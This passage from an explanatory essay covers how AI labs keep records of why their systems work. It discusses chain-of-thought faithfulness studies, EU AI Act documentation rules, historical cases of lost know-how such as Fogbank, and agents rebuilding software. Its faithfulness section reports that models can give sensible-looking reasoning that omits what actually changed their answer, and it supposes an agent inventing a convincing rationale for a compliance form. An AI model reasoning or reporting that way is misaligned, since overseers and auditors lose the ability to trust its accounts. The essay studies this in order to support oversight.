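Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than comparable models not trained to reason. That study tested only one kind of hint, an answer suggested by the user, on one set of exam questions. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible answer, so a company that stores only the final messages could be discarding the better record.

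Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the part that was removed or altered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it for the task. At other times it is "performative", and the model keeps writing long after it has reached an answer.

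In the invented case, the March agent could hardly have found the freezes without working through the measurements, so its reasoning is likely to match what it did. The auditor can also check the commands it ran and their outputs, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. The April agent's sentence about a 50-second margin is weaker evidence. That agent had just seen the number 230 in another script, which is much like seeing a hint, and could have copied it without any reasoning.

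These experiments mostly used short questions, and the 2025 studies used models that are now old, so the percentages may be quite different for a current agent that works on a cluster all night. But the experiments do show that a model can give a clear, sensible reason that leaves out what changed its answer.

An engineer can also copy a number and justify it later, but it's hard to run an experiment on her memory. With an agent, the auditor could restore the April files and, using the same model version, run the task 20 times with the other cluster's script and 20 times without it. He would need many runs because an agent does not always make the same choice. If the agent chose 230 in 18 runs with the script and only 2 without, the script was probably the main influence. If the supplier has retired that model version, a newer model can only offer an explanation based on the old records.

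A company with access to the model's internals may eventually be better able to check its written reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the model's internal activity into words at each step and train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning departs from it. This method requires the model itself, so a lab that keeps only the text of its logs could not apply it later.

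### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document some of their reasons. Under *Article 53*, they must write technical documentation for each model, including its training and testing, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

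The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the Commission's AI Office would be able to enforce the rules a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The office has therefore been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the main delays apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Developers of these systems must also document why they made key design choices, but most of their duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission's text of Article 53, updated to 27 July 2026, shows no changes.

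Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The record-keeping terms come from the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) and the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* and *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

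| What the developer documents | Who it applies to | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| How and why it made key design choices in training (about 200 words) | All signatories to the transparency chapter | Earlier versions for 10 years after the model's release |
| Model architecture, evaluations and safety measures | Most advanced models | At least 10 years after release |
| Key decisions in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and justifications for certain methods | Most advanced models | No separate period given |
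| Events and causes of serious incidents | Most advanced models | At least 5 years |

### Would an agent's records be enough?

Neither Article 53 nor Annex XI specifies who must write the documentation, so an agent may presumably draft it. The developer remains responsible for it either way. Neither text requires identifying which lines of code an agent wrote, although *Tracybot* describes the AI Act as pushing companies toward clear credit for AI.

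A regulator is also unlikely to ask about a single timeout setting. In 200 words, a lab could explain why it chose its training method and perhaps its main settings, but not the thousands of smaller choices in its scripts. The lab could therefore meet the requirement even if it couldn't explain much of its training system.

An agent could also invent a convincing reason to fill in the form, but Annex XI requires the actual rationale. The transparency chapter further requires companies to control the documented information for quality and integrity and protect it from unintended changes. Git and a chain of hashes help with unintended changes, but to check quality, someone has to compare the stated reason with evidence from the time of the decision.

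Companies also need the logs for incident reports. Under the safety chapter, a company must send a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning of its model's involvement, depending on the harm. The final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident and must contain a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. If an agent's session was part of the cause and the company had left Claude Code set to delete transcripts after 30 days, the transcript could be gone before the final report was due.

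The safety chapter also defines an "independent external" party as a person or organization with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An agent is legally neither a person nor an organization, so it cannot fill that role, even if it comes from a competitor. An outside auditor can still use agents to search the logs, but he has to reach the conclusions himself. His work would be much easier if the people who made the lab's few largest decisions had each written down their reasons on the day they decided.

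## Rebuilding a system or changing supplier when the people or the agent are gone

An auditor wants to know why a system is the way it is. A company that has lost its engineers or its agents has a more urgent job, which is to keep the system running and sometimes to build it again. How much its files and logs help depends on what it has lost. At the invented lab, the cases might look like this:

| What happens | What files and logs still provide | What the lab lacks |
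|---|---|---|
| The engineers leave | Settings, procedures and any reasons that somebody recorded | Unrecorded reasons, and the judgment to tell when a recorded one no longer applies |
| The agent is unavailable | Instruction files, skills and runbooks that people can read | A quick way to search logs that are too long for people |
| The supplier or the model changes | Plain-text files, and any memories the lab can export | Memories it cannot export, and assurance that the new model will use the same text in the same way |

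The best-documented cases of the first kind come from outside software. In these cases, people tried to copy or remake a physical device from records, with little or no help from its previous makers.

### Copying a laser from journal articles

In the 1970s, Collins visited the builders of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it early in 1970. Collins (1974) found in *The TEA Set* that British scientists had learned from the published articles mainly that such a laser was possible. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

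Part of the gap was deliberate, because scientists who feared competition answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the visitor often didn't know what to ask. But laboratories with working lasers also left out details they hadn't realized were important. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that builders who worked from a circuit diagram made the crucial lead too long because they naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. A scientist who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it close to the top electrode.

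The information could also make the requirements seem stricter than they were. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this could not make the electrodes. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded. Collins estimates that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

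The laboratories finished the work through visits, telephone calls and staff who moved between them. Many builders had to visit again or phone after a first attempt failed. Collins avoided claiming that nobody could ever succeed from publications alone. Toward the end of the study, a much fuller article appeared, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first phoned its authors, and changed the electrode material after the call.

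### Copying a bomb from a spy's description

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons, because part of the skill exists only in people. One of their main cases is the first Soviet bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the original project.

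Fuchs's description did not cover the practical engineering. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie quotes the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, as saying that the information did not substantially reduce the amount of experimental work. The Soviet team had to work out how to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive and detonate them all at the same moment. It did this through extensive tests and with the help of senior engineers, who joined to take charge of the work the physicists were bad at.

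The four years are a poor measure of the missing knowledge because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. The description did save some effort by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer designs at once. MacKenzie also acknowledges evidence against a strong version of the argument. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, although most of their programs had little contact with earlier ones. Capable people can evidently recreate practical knowledge with enough time and money.

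The American designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had far better records than the Soviet team. Their simulation programs ran to as many as a million lines, but one designer estimated that these explained at most 95% of the physical phenomena and sometimes only half. Experienced designers knew which results to trust, as an experienced engineer may know whether a training run is going well. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer needed about five years to become useful. MacKenzie points out that some of this testimony came from people who were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress how little the records could do.

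### The impurity in Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the American W76 warhead. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed to make the material again. According to a federal audit, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Nearly all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the factory.

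NNSA saw the danger and sensibly planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant, and develop a substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, and work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because the agency moved the money elsewhere. It also put off the substitute until 2007, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In March 2007, it found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the trouble cost $69 million, of which $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant on standby.

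TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts the cause from an article published by Los Alamos. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new version removed an impurity that the warhead needed and the old process had left in. The agency had to change the new process so that enough of the impurity remained. Apparently nobody in the 1980s had recorded that the impurity was essential, and perhaps nobody knew. If so, even interviewing every retired expert might not have revealed it.

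NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blamed the difficulty of starting any complex production line from scratch, and conceded only that the loss of experienced staff had "complicated" the work. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the agency may well have had a list of steps and still not known enough to make the material from it.

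### Why code is easier, and when it isn't

Code is easier to reproduce than lasers and warheads. As MacKenzie notes, it is much easier to copy a program than to write it. The lab can copy its launch script with the 230 in it, and the copy will work as well as the original on the same cluster even if nobody remembers the reason for the number.

Software is also easier to test. A programmer can run most tests hundreds of times a day, whereas each weapons test was expensive and politically sensitive. Weapons designers also could not put instruments where they wanted them inside a bomb, because the bomb would not have worked with them there.

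Both advantages shrink when a program depends on things outside it. An exact copy of old code may fail to run because its libraries have changed. A training cluster includes hardware that the lab can't copy, and a test on thousands of GPUs is expensive. A freeze that happens twice a year is unlikely to appear in an afternoon of tests.

If the lab rewrites the code, it loses the benefit of exact copying. An agent working from a description of the launch script may take 230 for an oversight and choose 60 instead. The new script would then pass every test until the next freeze. The Fogbank team made a similar mistake when it produced a cleaner material.

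### Agents that rebuild software from documents

A company may have to rebuild a system from documents because it has lost the code or never had access to it, or may choose to because it wants a fresh version. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that this need not be a problem, because the specification is the lasting record and agents can in principle regenerate the program from it at any time. The paper's evidence is that Claude Code wrote a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then correctly wrote another version of itself from the same specification.

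Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to revive a program from its documentation, so this result is striking. But the program is small, and a model's training data already includes a lot about coding agents, so the model could fill in most of what the specification left out. The hopeful view needs to be tested on software with more peculiarities.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, gave agents ten tasks with scientific software that no longer ran. In some tasks the software relied on libraries that had since changed, and in others the researchers had deleted a central module. The results were checked by programs the agents couldn't see, which in several tasks compared them with the original software's output. Claude Fable 5.1 completed every task at least once and succeeded in 26 of its 34 recorded runs. It had the most trouble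 with PyMOL, a program for displaying molecules, and got the 2019 version working with a recent version of Python in two of six runs.

One task resembles the situation of a team whose colleagues have left. The researchers deleted the core module of deepimpute, a package for analyzing data from single cells. Agents had to rebuild the module from the scientific paper, the README file and the remaining code, and Fable 5.1 did so in all three runs. Because the package is older than the model, Fable 5.1 might have reproduced the module from its training data. The researchers therefore repeated the task with every name changed and the references to the paper removed. The rebuilt modules were much less similar to the original, with a line similarity of 0.03 to 0.44 instead of 0.51 to 0.96, but Fable 5.1 again succeeded in all three runs. It also passed eight of nine runs on software published after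 its training data ended.

The agents also had to write 13 engineering and business programs, such as a circuit simulator, from public standards, a specification and three worked examples. Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 met the criteria for all 13. These results are strong evidence that agents can recover working software when the rest of the program survives or a public standard defines the right answer.

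Agents did much worse in *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026). Models wrote design documents for 29 Python libraries, using files such as the README and a map of the dependencies between each library's parts. An agent then rebuilt each library from these documents, a description of its interface and some of its tests. The rebuilt libraries passed only about a third of the hidden tests. The pass rate was 33.7% when the agent had just a statement of the library's purpose, and about the same (35.8%) when it also had a list of requirements and a description of the architecture.

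The longer documents made the rebuilt libraries more like the originals in structure. A score for how closely the modules matched rose from 0.54 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. This might help an engineer who knew the old library find her way around the new one, but users would care more about the failed tests.

*SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gave agents no documents, so they had to learn what a program did by using it. They explored 54 real websites and Android apps through the screen, pointer and keyboard, and then had to build replicas. The best of five leading systems fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements. Agents missed some behavior because they never tried it, and failed to implement some of what they had seen. A company that loses access to a supplier's closed product could be in a similar position, although its staff would have used the product for years.

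The tasks and scoring differ too much to compare these rates directly. Still, the agents seem to do well where mathematics or a public standard determines what is correct, and badly where the correct behavior is defined by what one particular program does. An agent that knows accounting can fill gaps in a ledger's specification because it knows the ledger must balance. It can't work out from general knowledge how a library treats an unusual input, or why one cluster needs 230 seconds. A company's internal systems probably contain many such details.

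The company also needs a way to check whether the rebuilt system is correct. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their own checking programs, 24 of which made the programs reject correct work. In all but one case the researchers had at first blamed the model. Two of the defects let incorrect work pass. One program that simulated nothing passed as a simulator of fluid flow because the check relied on a figure reported by the program itself.

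Liu and colleagues recommend confirming that the prescribed method can reach the passing score, re-examining the check when several independent solutions agree but fail it, and recalculating any figure that a program reports about itself. A company could do this more easily while the old system is still running, because it could save the system's outputs for comparison. It should not count on agents to write the tests later from the documents alone, since *TestSuiteBench* (2026) reports that coding agents struggle to produce strong tests from specifications.

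### Changing the supplier or the model

A company that switches to another coding agent can keep its plain-text files but has to adapt them. Vaughan, in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, points out that a team using Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot must handle four formats and four sets of rules about which instructions override others. The open-source project Everything Claude Code tries to solve this with 249 skills meant to work in seven such tools.

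Instructions can still get lost in a move without anyone noticing. Suppose the lab switches from Claude Code to Codex and renames the CLAUDE.md in its west cluster's directory to AGENTS.md. Codex doesn't look for such files below its starting directory, so an agent started in the top directory would no longer receive the line about 230 seconds, even though the line would still be in the file.

Memories stored inside a supplier's product can be harder to move than files. SAP runs its own memory system, so it could presumably replace the Claude model that writes the entries and keep the entries. A company whose notes exist only in a supplier's service can take only what the supplier lets it export, and even a complete list of notes may lack the links, scores and search settings that made them useful. The company can test this before it has to leave by exporting everything once and having a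 competitor's agent do ordinary work with the export.

It is less clear how well instructions refined with one model will work with another. Vaughan writes that plain-language instructions transfer across agents, but the results cited compare ways of running such instructions and don't test the same instructions with different models. Xu and Wu's experiment gives some reason for doubt, since a team that relied on Claude Code to warn it about outdated instructions would lose most of those warnings if it switched to Codex.

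Liu and colleagues also ran eight models through Claude Code with the same specifications. This at least shows that a company can replace the model and keep the software around it. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each completed all 13 programs, Sonnet 5 completed ten, and Haiku 4.5 completed two. Three versions of GPT-5.6 completed nine, six and five, and GLM-5.3 flash completed seven.

Most of that spread presumably reflects the models' abilities, but settings matter too. In an early trial, GLM-5.3 flash failed to produce a working circuit simulator in 100 turns (steps in which the model responds or uses a tool) but succeeded when the limit was 200. Fable 5.1 averaged about 21 turns per program, and Opus 5 about 74. A company that switched from Fable 5.1 to another model but kept the turn limit it had chosen for Fable 5.1 might wrongly conclude that the new model couldn't do the work.

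Some instructions describe the system, while others correct the habits of a particular model. The three-minute freezes on the west cluster are a fact about the hardware, so any agent will need to be told about them. Palcuie's note about lost caches corrected Claude's tendency to blame rising demand. A model without that tendency might not need the note, and the note could even mislead it. Keeping the two kinds of instruction apart would let the company carry over the facts and test the corrections again. Such a test takes some work, because even a moderate difference shows up only over more than a hundred tasks, by Khatri's estimate.

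### When the agents run on the broken service

At Anthropic, a bad enough failure can leave Claude unable to answer, so Palcuie and the other reliability engineers have to repair the service without its help. They can still read the skills they wrote for Claude, but the logs may be far too long for people to search the way an agent can.

The 926 words are enough to regenerate the program only while a capable model is running. In the experiment, Claude Code had to write the first agent before that agent could write the next. Compiler writers have long had a similar problem, and Monperrus makes the same comparison. A compiler written in its own language needs a working compiler to translate it, so they have to keep an earlier one.

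An AI company could therefore keep an older model on separate machines, or pay for access to a competitor's. The benefit depends on how much the main agent and the spare have in common. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together for

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that 0.2 percentage points of each agent's 1% come from a fault they share, such as a failure of the company's login system. Both are then down for at least 0.2% of the time, which is more than 17 hours a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why the company should look for shared parts before it pays for a more reliable spare.

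The spare agent also needs permission to work on the servers and a current copy of the instructions, stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the failed service. Someone has to test the spare agent regularly, and that is easy to put off, as NNSA's work at the pilot plant was when other programs needed the money. The company can also keep a team that practises repairing the service without any agent.
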